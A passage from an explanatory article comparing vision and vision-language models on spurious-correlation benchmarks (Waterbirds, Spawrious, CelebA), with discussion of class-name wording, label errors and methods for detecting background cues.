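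| Model | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, all test images | *Spawrious*, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 70.6% | 86.5% | 73% to 86% |
| CLIP (a large version) | 31.5% | 60.0% | 80% to 92% |
| SAM3 | 38.0% | 64.1% | 51% to 64% |
| ResNet-50, standard training on the benchmark | 74.9% | 93.6% | 35% to 89% |

The ranges cover the six designs of *Spawrious*. Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which reasons in text before it answers, came close to the trained ResNet-50 in the worst group of Waterbirds when it was instructed to ignore the background. Without that instruction, its performance dropped considerably, although the paper doesn't say by how much.

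That seems at odds with the finding by Hosseini and colleagues that, on ordinary photographs, telling models which objects might act as spurious cues made no meaningful difference. Newer models may follow such an instruction better. A planted background is also easier to ignore on request, since it is everything except the bird, whereas the cues in ordinary photographs were objects that often belong in the scene.

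CLIP's results suggest that the wording of the class names is a separate problem. CLIP did worse than any trained method on Waterbirds but very well on the dogs. It picks the class whose name best fits the image, and web captions mention corgis far more often than "landbirds". Its score of 60% over all Waterbirds images, where guessing gives 50%, may mostly reflect a weak link between the class names and the images. SAM3 has the same problem because it outlines whatever object the user names, and its answer here was the class whose outline covered the larger area. The instructions for Qwen3-VL didn't define the two classes either, which makes its 70.6% hard to compare with the 2025 results.

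Reusing an existing benchmark also means reusing its label errors. On CelebA, Qwen2-VL recognised 96.6% of blond men, the group on which trained classifiers often score below 50%. Many of the remaining mismatches with the labels involved hair colours that people couldn't agree on either.

Hosseini and colleagues prefer to look for cues in ordinary photographs. Their program has GPT-4 suggest up to 32 objects that often accompany a target, ranks photographs by how clearly an object detector finds each one, and compares how well a model recognizes the target in the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked photographs. For everyday objects, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 88.0% with the most influential cue to 67.6% without it. Part of this 20.4-point drop comes from picking the largest of many differences. Random rankings, treated similarly, gave a drop of 10.6 points.

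A planted dataset can still be useful for a pretrained model. Researchers can train the model further on the planted images, which again tests a training procedure with a known p. Or they can use only the test images and run whichever of the five checks still apply. They can't compare training at several values of p, but they can have the model name the object on plain grey, to confirm that it recognizes the classes, and then give it the same question about the empty background. A model that reports a water bird on an empty lake would probably also report one when a sparrow is in front of the lake.
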